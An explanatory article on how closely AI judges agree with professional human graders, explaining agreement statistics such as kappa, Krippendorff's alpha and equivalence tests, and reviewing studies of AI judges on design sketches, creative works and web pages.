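# How reliably AI judges agree with professional human graders, and why agreement on design is low

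## How an AI judge is compared with a professional grader

An AI judge is a language model, or a model that also reads images, that grades a piece of work. The model receives the work, the brief and grading instructions, and returns a verdict, often with a few sentences of reasons. The appeal is mostly practical. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tested AI judges on a dental-hygiene coaching program, describes them as cheaper and faster than human grading.

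Most AI judges grade the output of other models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers, besides testing models this way, use the verdicts to train them and have judges label data that people used to label by hand. AI judges also grade people's work. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon describe how their company, No More Marking, assesses schoolchildren's essays with 90% AI and 10% human judgments.

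AI judges stand in for human graders, so most studies test them by having both grade the same work and computing some form of agreement rate. The result depends a good deal on what the graders had to decide and which statistic the researchers used.

### What a judge has to decide

Suppose a bank wants a login screen for its phone app and gets two versions based on the same brief. Version A is white and nearly empty, with one large button. Version B is dark, with a photograph behind the form and four ways to sign in.

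In a *pairwise comparison*, the grader sees both versions and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In *absolute scoring*, the grader sees each version alone and gives it a score, such as 7 out of 10. In *rubric checking*, the grader marks each criterion on a written list as met or not, and the marks add up to a total. The criteria might include whether the password field has a label and whether a user with poor eyesight can read the button.

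*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) weighs pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two pieces of work, against absolute scoring, in which it scores each piece separately. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten screens to 4,950 for a hundred. Absolute scoring needs only one verdict per screen, but it can miss a small difference between two good pieces of work, and its scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when someone replaces the judge's model.

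For *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) recruited 194 designers, web developers, researchers and other professionals to rank ten AI website builders. They used pairwise comparison because designers interpret rating scales differently. For each comparison, participants looked at two sites and answered one question: "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" They could not choose a tie.

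### Why professionals set the standard

Unlike a spelling test, a login screen has no answer key, so someone has to judge which version is better. In creative fields, that is usually a person who makes or assesses such work for a living. *UI-Bench* draws on that experience with its client-delivery question, which is meant to get a professional decision from graders and keep personal liking out of it.

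In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile published the *consensual assessment technique*, a method for measuring creativity. It defines a product as creative to the extent that people who know the field, judging independently, agree that it is. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) sets out the rules. Judges may not confer, and they receive no training, definition of creativity or rubric. They rate the products against each other rather than against the masterpieces of the field. Each judge sees the products in a different random order, since a shared order could produce agreement by itself. When the task is new, the judges also rate technical execution and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal, so that the researcher can check whether the creativity ratings measure something distinct from these qualities.

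Rubrics are banned because if a researcher first teaches the judges what to look for, their later agreement may show only that the teaching worked. Agreement among experts without that training is stronger evidence that their own judgments match.

The technique then needs a number for how well the panel agrees. Amabile's original choice was the Spearman–Brown formula, which takes the number of judges $n$ and the average correlation $r$ between any two of them:

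$$\text{reliability} = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Researchers usually accept an inter-rater reliability of 0.70 or more. *A scattered CAT*, a critical review of the consensual assessment technique, reports that psychologists reached 0.73 and art teachers 0.88 in Amabile's 1982 work on children's collages (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019).

This figure describes the panel's average grade and is a poor guide to the reliability of any one member. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), ten expert poets rated more than 200 poems and reached a panel reliability of 0.83. Working backwards with the formula, the average correlation between two of those poets was only about 0.33. College students in the same study reached 0.94, but there were 106 of them, and their reliability fell to 0.53 when the group was cut to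 ten. A panel can therefore be highly reliable even when its members disagree a lot, and that individual disagreement matters when a researcher compares an AI judge with one designer.

How much expertise the judges need is less settled than the technique's reputation suggests. Cseh and Jeffries cite a study of fashion illustrations in which three experts agreed with each other no better than three novices did, and conclude that it is unclear when expertise is vital. Almost everyone is familiar with collages, but judging poetry seems to require more background, and judging work in medicine surely does.

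Amabile's definition also makes a rating correct by definition if the right observers independently agree on it, as Hennessey and colleagues state explicitly. In other fields, whether agreement makes a rating correct is an open question. When the experts disagree, the technique provides no definite rating for an AI judge to match.

### Reliability and validity

Outside consensual assessment, researchers distinguish between the reliability and validity of a grade. A grade is *reliable* if the same work would get the same grade next week or from another grader, and *valid* if it measures the quality that people wanted to measure. Christodoulou and Wheadon illustrate the difference with a ten-word spelling test, which every marker would score the same way but which would reveal very little about a child's writing. Their more extreme example is an AI judge that measures only the length of an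 essay, so its marks would be perfectly consistent but close to worthless.

Random error lowers reliability. It occurs when a grader judges the same work differently from one occasion to the next, and averaging several verdicts reduces it. Averaging verdicts from the same judge does not remove systematic error, which lowers validity because the grader errs in the same direction every time.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which two small AI judges gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges in four domains more directly, by making small edits to texts. Some edits changed only the style, so the judge's verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed the substance, so the verdict should have shifted in a direction that human annotators had established. On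 a scale where 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.945 for holding steady under the style edits and 0.319 for responding to the substantive ones. They tended to notice when a claim had become broader but largely missed it when a claim had become more strongly worded.

Comparing an AI judge with professional graders tests the judge's validity. Measurement theorists call this kind of evidence *convergent validity*, meaning that a new instrument's results agree with those of one people already trust. The test depends on that trust being justified. Chehbouni and colleagues traced SummEval, a widely used set of human grades for news summaries, through several later papers on AI judges. The original graders saw five summaries side by side and rated each from 1 to 5. In the later papers, AI judges scored summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and some papers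 reworded or dropped the definition of "fluency". Because the human graders and the AI judges were answering different questions, a high or low correlation between their scores is hard to interpret.

### Measures of agreement

*Percent agreement* is the plainest measure, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{items with the same verdict}}{\text{all items}}$$

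Guessing inflates percent agreement. Two people who toss coins to choose between versions A and B will agree half the time. The problem gets worse when one verdict is common. Suppose two graders check whether login screens have a labelled password field, and each answers "yes" to 90% of the screens at random, without looking. They will both say "yes" on 81% of the screens and both say "no" on 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

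*Cohen's kappa* takes this out. It is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that the graders could have achieved beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. It equals the product of the two graders' rates for each verdict, added up over all verdicts. In the password example, that is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. The two graders who never looked get a kappa of 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and graders who agree less often than chance get a negative value.

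For a design example, take two designers who agree on 62.4% of their choices between two screens, the average that Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, found among 20 professionals. The choices split almost evenly between the two options, so chance gives 0.5:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.624 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.248$$

Agreement on 62% of choices is only about a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, which is what kappa measures. In law, *LexRubric* (2026) reports that an AI judge (Qwen3.6-27B) agreed with three legal experts on 79.36% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.589. That is more than twice the kappa for the 62% result, though the agreement rates differ by only about 17 percentage points.

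Kappa takes two graders at a time. For a larger group, researchers either average it over all the pairs or use *Krippendorff's alpha*, which starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two grades of the same item. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two grades drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of item. For a choice between A and B, each disagreement counts as 1. For numerical scores, researchers usually square the difference, so a 4 against an 8 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Researchers can also compute alpha when some grades are missing, such as when not every designer has graded every screen. In the design example, the observed disagreement is 0.376 and the expected disagreement is about 0.5, so alpha is again 0.248.

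*Kendall's tau* compares two rankings. Take every possible pair of items, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. For $n$ items there are $N = n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N}$$

If the rankings are strict, meaning that neither contains a tie, every pair falls into one group or the other. Then $D = N - C$, and the formula becomes

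$$\tau = \frac{C - (N - C)}{N} = 2\,\frac{C}{N} - 1$$

For two rankings without ties, tau is twice the share of pairs they put in the same order, minus 1. Five login screens make ten pairs, so if a designer and an AI judge order eight of those pairs the same way, tau is 0.6. The same formula gives kappa for two-way choices that are evenly split, so 62.4% agreement is 0.248 on either measure. A tau of 0.25 means the two rankings agree on about five pairs in eight.

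Two further measures apply to scores. *Pearson correlation* shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from -1 to 1. It ignores the level of the scores, and this matters more than one might expect. Here are five invented scores from a designer and from a judge who is always one point too generous:

| Login screen | Designer | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 |
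| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |

The correlation and tau are both exactly 1. Exact agreement is 0 because the designer and the judge never give the same score, and kappa is about -0.19. If the bank accepts any screen that scores 7 or more, the designer passes two screens and the judge passes three.

The *intraclass correlation* is a family of measures designed for this case. It gives the share of the variation in all the scores that comes from real differences between the items. One version, for consistency, ignores a constant shift between graders and gives 1 here. Another, for absolute agreement, counts the shift as error and gives 0.83. Alpha with squared differences gives 0.80. Papers do not always state which version they used. The generous judge's shift does not affect which of five screens scores best, but it can change which ones reach a pass mark.

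### What happens to ties

The agreement rate in pairwise comparisons also depends on how ties are counted. For example, a designer and an AI judge might each compare the same 100 pairs of screens. They both name a winner on 60 pairs, and name the same one on 51 of those. They both call a tie on 10 pairs, and only one of them calls a tie on the remaining 30. If a tie counts as a third possible verdict, they agree on $51 + 10 = 61$ of the 100 pairs, or 61%. If pairs that either of them called a tie are excluded, they agree on 51 of 60, or 85%.

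Both figures are correct, but dropping ties tends to remove the close calls and keep the easy ones. It also raises the agreement expected by chance from about a third to a half, if the verdicts are equally common. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on an emotional-support system, reports both figures for pairs of AI judges. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, agreed on 66% of comparisons with ties included and 82% without them. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) usefully reports both the accuracy on decided pairs and the *coverage*, which is the share of pairs on which the judge made a decision. In the invented example above, the 85% applies only to the 60% of pairs on which both graders made a decision.

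### Where the claim of human-level agreement began

The claim that AI judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other goes back to a June 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote a set of 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, in eight categories, including writing, mathematics, coding and the humanities. Six models answered the questions, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a small model that had not been trained as an assistant. Human graders then saw a question with two anonymous answers and voted for the better one or for a tie. GPT-4 also judged pairs this way. It saw each pair twice, once in each order, and if its verdict changed, the researchers recorded a tie.

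| Who agrees with whom | First question, ties counted | First question, ties dropped | Follow-up, ties counted | Follow-up, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise comparison) and a person | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (absolute scoring) and a person | 60% | 85% | 59% | 84% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |

The well-known figure of "over 80%" agreement excludes ties. On the first question, excluding them cut the comparisons between GPT-4 and people from 1,343 to 859, a drop of more than a third. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with people was three percentage points higher than people's agreement with each other on the first question and one point lower on the follow-up. Zheng and colleagues put chance agreement at a third with ties and a half without. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's 85% without ties becomes 0.70, and its 66%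 with ties becomes 0.49.

GPT-4 could agree with people more often than they agreed with each other without grading any better than they did. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that sides with the majority will therefore beat the average agreement between people. It should instead be compared with a human ceiling, which is the agreement that an additional competent person would reach with the same panel. The study offers a rough upper bound of this kind. With ties excluded, the majority vote matched individual voters in 90% of cases on the first question and 91% on the follow-up.

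The mix of models also raised agreement. GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time when two models were close in quality and nearly 100% when one was far better. The models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, so many pairs were very unequal. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's reasoning. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from human haste or uncertainty.

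The human judges were 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, who earned $20 for judging 20 questions. Zheng and colleagues called them experts because they considered them more skilled than average crowdworkers, but they were not professional graders, meaning people who grade the kind of work they are paid to produce or assess. A second set of votes came from ordinary visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with these voters 87% of the time excluding ties and 64% including them. Both groups graded only text from chatbots, not designs.

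Papers still cite the 80% figure long after the models that produced it fell out of use. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cited it in October 2026, and *MindTailor* used 63% and 81% as its reference points for human agreement. Newer AI judges have not matched that level of agreement with every kind of professional. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists compared answers from several AI models, and the researchers then had the models judge the same comparisons. The AI judges generally picked the same winner as the specialists, but their rankings diverged below first place. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8.

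## The view that AI judges can match professionals

Some researchers argue that AI judges can already stand in for experts on some kinds of work. Human experts are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. If two experts typically give the same sketch ratings a point apart, an AI judge shouldn't be expected to match an expert's rating more closely than that. Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Judges in Design* that an AI judge need not be perfect, "just within normal expert variation".

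Outside design, *PRBench* (2025) supports this view with rubric checks on professional reasoning tasks, where two AI judges reached a kappa of about 0.60 with experts, compared with 0.589 between experts. *TO-Agents* (2026) applies the argument more loosely to engineering designs. On one set, its AI judge agreed with four human reviewers less than they agreed with each other, but closely enough for the paper to suggest using it as a fifth reviewer. On the other set, the judge defaulted to middling scores and disagreed with the human reviewers.

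### The sketches and the graded examples

Edwards and colleagues used 934 early concept sketches of milk frothers. Most of the sketches' value lies in the idea and the handwritten notes. Two experts and three trained novices had rated each sketch from 1 to 6 for uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality. The experts qualified through graduate degrees or coursework in a design-related field, a looser standard than paid work as a designer. The novices had trained on examples that experts picked as highly creative or highly uncreative, for instance.

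In July 2026 Edwards and colleagues published a longer version in the *Journal of Mechanical Design*. It added 143 sketches of smartphone holders, which three experts had rated for uniqueness and for *technical goodness*, meaning how well the design suits 3D printing.

The AI judges learned from graded examples in the prompt, a method called *in-context learning* that requires no retraining. GPT-4o first transcribed the notes on each sketch. The prompt then gave the design task, the quality to rate, the scale and nine transcribed descriptions with their expert ratings, followed by the new design. The model had to describe the design and justify a rating before giving the number. In a pilot on 50 designs, nine examples worked best out of the numbers tried, which ranged from 1 to 20, and adding pictures of the examples did not help.

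The journal version compares five judges. One is off-the-shelf GPT-4o, given the new sketch but no examples. The other four were given the nine examples: GPT-4o with only a description of the new design, GPT-4o with the description and the sketch, and the reasoning models o1 and o3, each with both. All these models were more than a year old by late 2026.

For the milk frothers, the researchers took the examples from 50 sketches that both experts had rated the same. The examples covered the rating scale evenly. The researchers excluded those 50 sketches from the test, leaving about 875, and ran it three times with different examples.

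They estimate that an expert paid $200 an hour would cost $833 to rate 1,000 designs, while nine expert ratings plus o1 would cost about $181. The lower figure leaves out the cost of finding the nine examples. Two experts would have to grade many more than nine designs to find nine that they rate identically, with ratings spread from 1 to 6.

### Nine tests of a match

Edwards and colleagues compared each AI judge with each of the two experts separately and counted how many of nine tests the judge passed. Most of the pass marks depend on how well the experts agreed with each other.

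| Test | What it measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | Agreement beyond chance, with part credit for near misses | At least 80% of the experts' figure |
| Intraclass correlation | Absolute agreement between scores | At least 80% |
| Mean absolute error | Average gap between two ratings of the same sketch | At most 120% |
| Mean difference | Whether one rater scores higher overall | At most 120% |
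| Limits of agreement | Spread of the gaps on individual sketches | At most 120% |
| Equivalence test | Whether the mean difference is reliably below a margin | Within one point |
| Friedman and Wilcoxon tests | Whether one rater's scores are systematically shifted | No significant difference |
| Spearman correlation | Whether two raters put the sketches in a similar order | At least 80% |
| Top-set overlap | Whether two raters pick the same best sketches | At least 80% |

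To measure top-set overlap, the researchers took each rater's top 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. At each cutoff, they divided the number of sketches in both raters' sets by the number in at least one, then combined the results across cutoffs.

Edwards and colleagues explain that without the 20% allowance, most AI judges would have failed nearly every test, because they agreed with an expert less closely than the two experts agreed with each other. A judge rated "as good as an expert" could therefore be up to 20% worse on most of these measures.

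### How equivalence testing works

An ordinary significance test cannot show that two raters are alike. If it finds no difference, the sample may just have been too small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a procedure that starts from the opposite assumption, that a difference large enough to matter exists:

1. Choose a margin, $\Delta$, below which a difference is too small to matter.
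2. Test whether the data rule out a true mean difference of $-\Delta$ or lower.
3. Test whether they rule out a true mean difference of $+\Delta$ or higher.
4. Declare equivalence only if the data rule out both, usually at the 5% level.

For two raters who score the same $N$ sketches, let $\bar d$ be the mean difference between their scores and $s$ the standard deviation of the differences. The two test statistics are

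$$t_L = \frac{\bar d + \Delta}{s/\sqrt{N}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\bar d - \Delta}{s/\sqrt{N}}$$

With several hundred sketches, $t_L$ must be above about 1.65 and $t_U$ below about -1.65.

A rater can pass this test with ratings that are essentially unrelated to the expert's, because the test compares averages over all the sketches, so ratings that are far too high can cancel out ratings that are far too low. This happened with one trained novice in the journal version's first run on creativity. Expert 1 scored the 875 sketches 0.88 points lower than this novice on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of about 1.82. With a margin of 1, $t_L$ is about 1.95 and $t_U$ about -30.5, so the novice passes. But the novice's kappa with Expert 1 was -0.01, and the Spearman correlation was -0.02.

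The choice of margin also affects the result. Lakens recommends the smallest difference that would matter in practice or, failing that, the smallest one the study has the resources to detect. Medicine sometimes has outside evidence of how large a difference matters. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain on a 100 mm scale, where patients say they feel "slightly better" after a 9 mm change.

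Edwards and colleagues instead based their margin on how much the experts disagreed. Two experts' ratings of the same sketch differed by 1.08 points on average, so the researchers set the margin at one point. But the equivalence test compares overall averages, not ratings of individual sketches. On creativity, the experts' ratings of a sketch differed by 1.26 points on average, but their overall averages differed by only 0.20, a fifth of the margin. With a margin of half a point, none of the five AI judges would have passed the test against Expert 1 in that run, and two would have passed against Expert 2.

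Edwards and colleagues concede in the 2025 version that a smaller margin might produce fewer findings of equivalence. They also warn against relying on any single test, citing a novice who passed the equivalence test on drawing quality but failed on kappa and rank correlation. Counting how many of nine tests a rater passes helps, but some of the tests are easy, and the novice whose creativity ratings were unrelated to Expert 1's still passed three.

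### Results for each quality

The table gives the average number of tests passed, out of nine, in the journal version, first against Expert 1 and then against Expert 2. The last column gives the best novice result for the frothers and the third expert's result for the phone holders.

| Quality | GPT-4o, no examples | o1, with examples | o3, with examples | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
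| Frothers: uniqueness | 2.0 / 2.0 | 7.3 / 8.7 | 7.7 / 7.0 | 9.0 / 9.0 |
| Frothers: creativity | 2.0 / 3.0 | 4.0 / 5.7 | 4.0 / 7.0 | 4.0 / 5.0 |
| Frothers: drawing quality | 7.3 / 8.0 | 8.0 / 7.3 | 4.3 / 8.7 | 5.0 / 8.0 |
| Frothers: usefulness | 2.7 / 1.7 | 2.7 / 1.3 | 3.7 / 1.7 | 3.3 / 2.0 |
| Phone holders: uniqueness | 2.7 / 6.0 | 5.7 / 4.3 | 3.3 / 8.3 | 7.7 / 9.0 |
| Phone holders: technical goodness | 4.3 / 4.0 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 5.0 / 7.3 | 9.0 / 9.0 |

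The best evidence for this view comes from ratings of the frothers' uniqueness. The two experts agreed fairly well on these, with a kappa of 0.54 in the 2025 version, and o1's agreement with each expert was close to that. The best novices did slightly better. On drawing quality, GPT-4o did well without any examples, perhaps because it had already learned in training what a good drawing looks like.

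On creativity, o3 was closer to Expert 2 than Expert 1 was, by both average error and rank correlation. The claim that AI judges can exceed expert agreement is based on this result. However, the experts agreed little with each other, with a kappa of only 0.24 in the first run. In that run, o3 matched that kappa with Expert 2 but reached only 0.15 with Expert 1.

The experts agreed with each other most on usefulness, with a kappa of 0.59 in the 2025 version, but the AI judges did worst on it, with most of their kappas between 0.14 and 0.35. When Expert 2 was the reference, the top judge beat only one of the three novices on usefulness, although the journal abstract says that reasoning judges outperform two of them on every quality. Edwards and colleagues suggest that experts judge usefulness by specialist rules of thumb that a few examples do not convey.

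Because the pass mark depends on how much the experts agree with each other, a judge can agree less with an expert and still pass more tests. In the first run of the 2025 study, o1 had a kappa of 0.35 with Expert 1 on usefulness and passed four tests. On creativity, where the experts agreed less with each other, its kappa with Expert 1 was only 0.15, but it passed five. A judge can therefore count as interchangeable with an expert on these tests and still be a poor guide to what another expert will think.

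### ChatGPT on a creativity panel

In *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence*, Addis, Attanasi and colleagues (2026) put an AI judge on a panel that judged 30 short works. Professionals in the cultural and creative industries had made the works with pen and paper in 15 minutes. Ten were drawings built around given shapes, ten were ways of getting from 27 to 6, and ten were stories that had to include ten given words.

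In 2016, four people scored the works for creativity on a scale of 1 to 10, using the consensual assessment technique. The scorers were two master's students, a postdoctoral researcher and a professional artist with experience in theatre and film. ChatGPT 5.2 later scored the same works in 20 separate sessions for each task, with no rubric or examples.

The researchers measured panel reliability with *Cronbach's alpha*, which, like the Spearman–Brown formula, rises with the number of raters and with how strongly their scores correlate. The four humans reached 0.776 over all 30 works. When ChatGPT replaced one of them, alpha ranged from 0.727 to 0.796, depending on which human it replaced and which of two selected sessions the researchers used. Some replacements therefore raised reliability and others lowered it, although the abstract says that replacing a human does not reduce it. Alpha varied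 more for the stories, from 0.485 to 0.763, compared with 0.626 for the human panel. Addis and colleagues reply that the drops for all 30 works are no larger than those from leaving out individual human judges.

Even a steady alpha would be weaker evidence than agreement on individual works. Three of the four panel members are still human, so much of alpha reflects how well they agree with each other. If ChatGPT replaces the person who agreed least with the rest, alpha can rise even if ChatGPT is only a moderately good judge. Like a correlation, Cronbach's alpha also doesn't change when one judge scores every work higher by the same amount, and ChatGPT scored all ten mathematical works above the human average.

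This can hide large differences in individual scores. One mathematical work received an average score of 2.00 from the humans and 7.55 from ChatGPT. One story received an average of 7.00 from the humans, while ChatGPT gave it 4 in all 20 sessions.

ChatGPT ranked the drawings much as the humans did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.889 between its average scores and theirs. The correlation was 0.541 for the mathematical works and 0.553 for the stories. Each group had ten works, so all three correlations are rough estimates.

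An average of four people's scores is easier to match than one person's, so those correlations should also be compared with how well a single human matches the others. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* for code summaries, descriptions of code changes and the readability of code. They held out each human rater in turn and compared that person with the median of the others. Overall, the best AI judges from the original studies fell short of the held-out humans, and the newer models GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 did not consistently do better. The alternative annotator test makes a similar comparison item by item. Addis and colleagues do not compare each human with the other three. Edwards and colleagues avoid the problem of averaged scores by using each expert's own ratings.

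In a second study, Addis and colleagues had ChatGPT score fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration alongside overall creativity. The four scores together accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the overall score. But ChatGPT gave all five scores in the same reply, so it may have adjusted them to fit each other. The researchers worry that such a judge could underrate a very simple but highly original work. They recommend using AI judges for early screening and leaving decisions to people where context and accountability matter.

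### How far the evidence reaches

There were few experts. The frother results come from one pair, and a different pair could have set a very different standard. For the uniqueness of phone holders, the three possible pairs of experts had kappas of 0.36, 0.42 and 0.66 in the first run. Edwards and colleagues used the pair with 0.42, which made the pass mark about 0.34. GPT-4o with text descriptions reached 0.50 with Expert 2 and passed easily. If they had used the pair with 0.66, the pass mark would have been 0.53 and GPT-4o would have failed, although o3 would still have passed with 0.55.

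The result also depends on which expert serves as the reference. When judging the same quality, o3 passed an average of 8.3 tests against Expert 2 but only 3.3 against Expert 1. Edwards and colleagues note that Expert 1 also diverged from the other two experts, and suggest that such an expert may be harder for an AI judge to learn from.

The examples in the prompt also came from the experts whose ratings the judge had to predict. This is a sensible way to build a judge for a particular team, but it gives little evidence of how well the judge would match professionals whose examples it had not seen. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) provides some similar evidence from law. AI judges that saw one expert's explanations mostly reached "fair" agreement with that expert on one of two questions, but the sample of 30 documents was too small to rely on.

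It is also unclear what AI judges learn from examples. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) notes that judges are commonly assumed to use such material, although the evidence is mixed. In the 2025 frother study, the examples seem to have taught GPT-4o mainly how generously to score. Without them, it rated uniqueness an average of 1.33 points above Expert 1. With nine examples and a description of the new sketch, its average was 0.23 points below the expert's. Its rank correlation with the expert barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.40. The comparison is imperfect because the description was added along with the examples. Correcting how generously a judge scores helps more with applying a pass mark than with choosing the best design.

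Finally, Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only early engineering sketches, which are quite different from finished designs, and they call for tests on computer models of products and on prototypes. GPT-4o sometimes did as well from the written description alone as with the sketch, and they suggest that the experts may have relied more on the text too. A judge can usefully assess the idea for a milk frother from a note about how it works, but text helps much less when two finished login screens have the same wording and differ only in spacing and colour. Reasoning models also showed no clear advantage on finished graphic design in *Can Vision Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (2026).

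## The view that AI judges fall short of professionals

In design, AI judges did best on rough sketches of early ideas. Some researchers argue that judges do worse on more open-ended or finished work, such as a working web page, because they miss things an experienced person would see. These researchers also doubt that better prompting can close the gap. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, trace the problem to the models themselves and think fixing it will take more than "merely refining evaluation protocols". Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, tested judges on marketing ideas and concluded that they "must not substitute for expert review".

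These two studies are the main evidence for the view. Both used models that were at least a year old by late 2026, and tests of newer judges have had more mixed results.

### Judging web pages

Li and colleagues took their material from WebDev Arena, where users request a web page, get versions from two models and vote on them. They started with 10,501 requests. After removing duplicates, unclear or harmful requests and pages that failed to load, they drew a sample and ended up with 654 pairs of pages.

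For one of the filters, the researchers had a model score each request from 0 to 10 for how much interaction it called for, and kept only those that scored 8 or more. The model's instructions gave a request for a "unique and incredibly beautiful design" as an example of a 3. The benchmark therefore leans towards interactive pages, such as a chess game or a copy of a chat app, and away from requests that are mainly about visual design.

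The researchers did not trust the users' votes. When two annotators judged 100 of the pairs again, they agreed with the original votes only 53% of the time and with each other 65% of the time, counting ties. The researchers then introduced rubrics, each a tree of yes-or-no checks, about 30 on average, covering the page's purpose, visible elements and interactive behaviour. On 50 pairs with handwritten rubrics, the annotators agreed 92% of the time. A third annotator tried rubrics written by Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 50 pairs and reached 90% agreement. Gemini then wrote the rubrics for the remaining pairs. In the final labels, one page won in 545 pairs and the other 109 were ties.

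The researchers tested 17 models as judges, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main pairwise test, the judge received the request, the code for both pages and, if it could read images, a screenshot of each. It scored each page from 1 to 5 on 13 criteria covering function, appearance, code quality and interactivity. The page with the higher total won, but a difference of one point or less counted as a tie.

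The table shows how often some of the judges agreed with the labels, counting ties. Digital design (websites and interfaces) made up about a third of the pairs.

| Judge | All pairs | Digital design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, pairwise comparison | 70.3% | 70.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, pairwise comparison | 70.2% | 72.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, absolute scoring | 63.9% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4.1, absolute scoring | 60.9% | 57.7% |
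| Agent that operates the page, absolute scoring | 60.6% | 59.9% |
| People, pairwise comparison | 84.6% | 84.2% |

The best judge was about 14 percentage points below people overall and about 12 points below them on digital design, so design was not an especially weak area for these judges. However, the filter had removed most requests that were mainly about looks.

Changing the prompt made little difference to agreement in pairwise comparison. GPT-4.1 agreed with the labels 68.7% of the time when it was asked only which page was better, with no criteria. Repeating the comparison with the pages swapped, to cancel out position bias, did not improve agreement. In absolute scoring, however, rubrics raised GPT-4.1's agreement from 60.9% to 65.0%.

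Some research on text has similar findings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that most choices about how to set up a judge, including how much it reasons, had only small effects. But it presents this as a good result, because the judges it tested were reliable on average whatever the setup. On software texts, He and colleagues found no consistent gain from having several AI agents judge together.

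The judges also relied much more on the code than on how the page looked. GPT-4.1's agreement fell by almost ten points when the code was removed, but by less than one point when the screenshots were. A designer would normally look at the page and might never open the code.

### Two things the judges missed

Li and colleagues diagnosed two main failures. The first is that judges often don't recognise that two different implementations do the same job. One rubric required a row where users could rate a "Demonstration" with stars, and the page had a similar row labelled "Presentation". The instructions allowed different wording, and a person accepted the row as equivalent, but a language model and an agent both rejected it.

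Second, judges don't reliably verify whether a feature works. To measure this, the researchers used 502 small tasks written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, such as clicking a "Market" tab and checking that a list of cryptocurrencies appears. They tried each task by hand and could complete 279 but not the other 223, often because a button did nothing or was missing.

GPT-4.1, which saw only the code, judged 75.1% of the tasks correctly. Its reported precision and recall imply that it passed about 97 of the 223 tasks that did not work. The code for a button can look sensible even if the button does nothing when clicked.

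An obvious remedy is a judge that opens the page and tries it. The researchers tested UI-TARS-1.5, a ByteDance model that operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It was also right 75.1% of the time, but it made different mistakes:

| Judge | Broken features passed, out of 223 | Working features rejected, out of 279 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading code | about 97 | about 28 |
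| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | about 42 | about 83 |

The agent missed fewer broken features, but it sometimes marked working features as broken because it could not find a button or complete a step. In the full benchmark, it was part of a three-stage system that planned the checks, carried them out and summarised the results, so a poor plan or a misread screen led to a wrong verdict. The system agreed with the labels on 60.6% of pairs. It scored each page separately using the rubrics, so this result is best compared with the 65.0% for GPT-4.1 and 66.3% for DeepSeek-V3 under the same method, rather than the 70% from pairwise comparison.

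The two kinds of judge can partly make up for each other's mistakes. When the researchers counted an interactive feature as working if either GPT-4.1 or the agent passed it, agreement rose slightly, from 65.0% to 66.2%.

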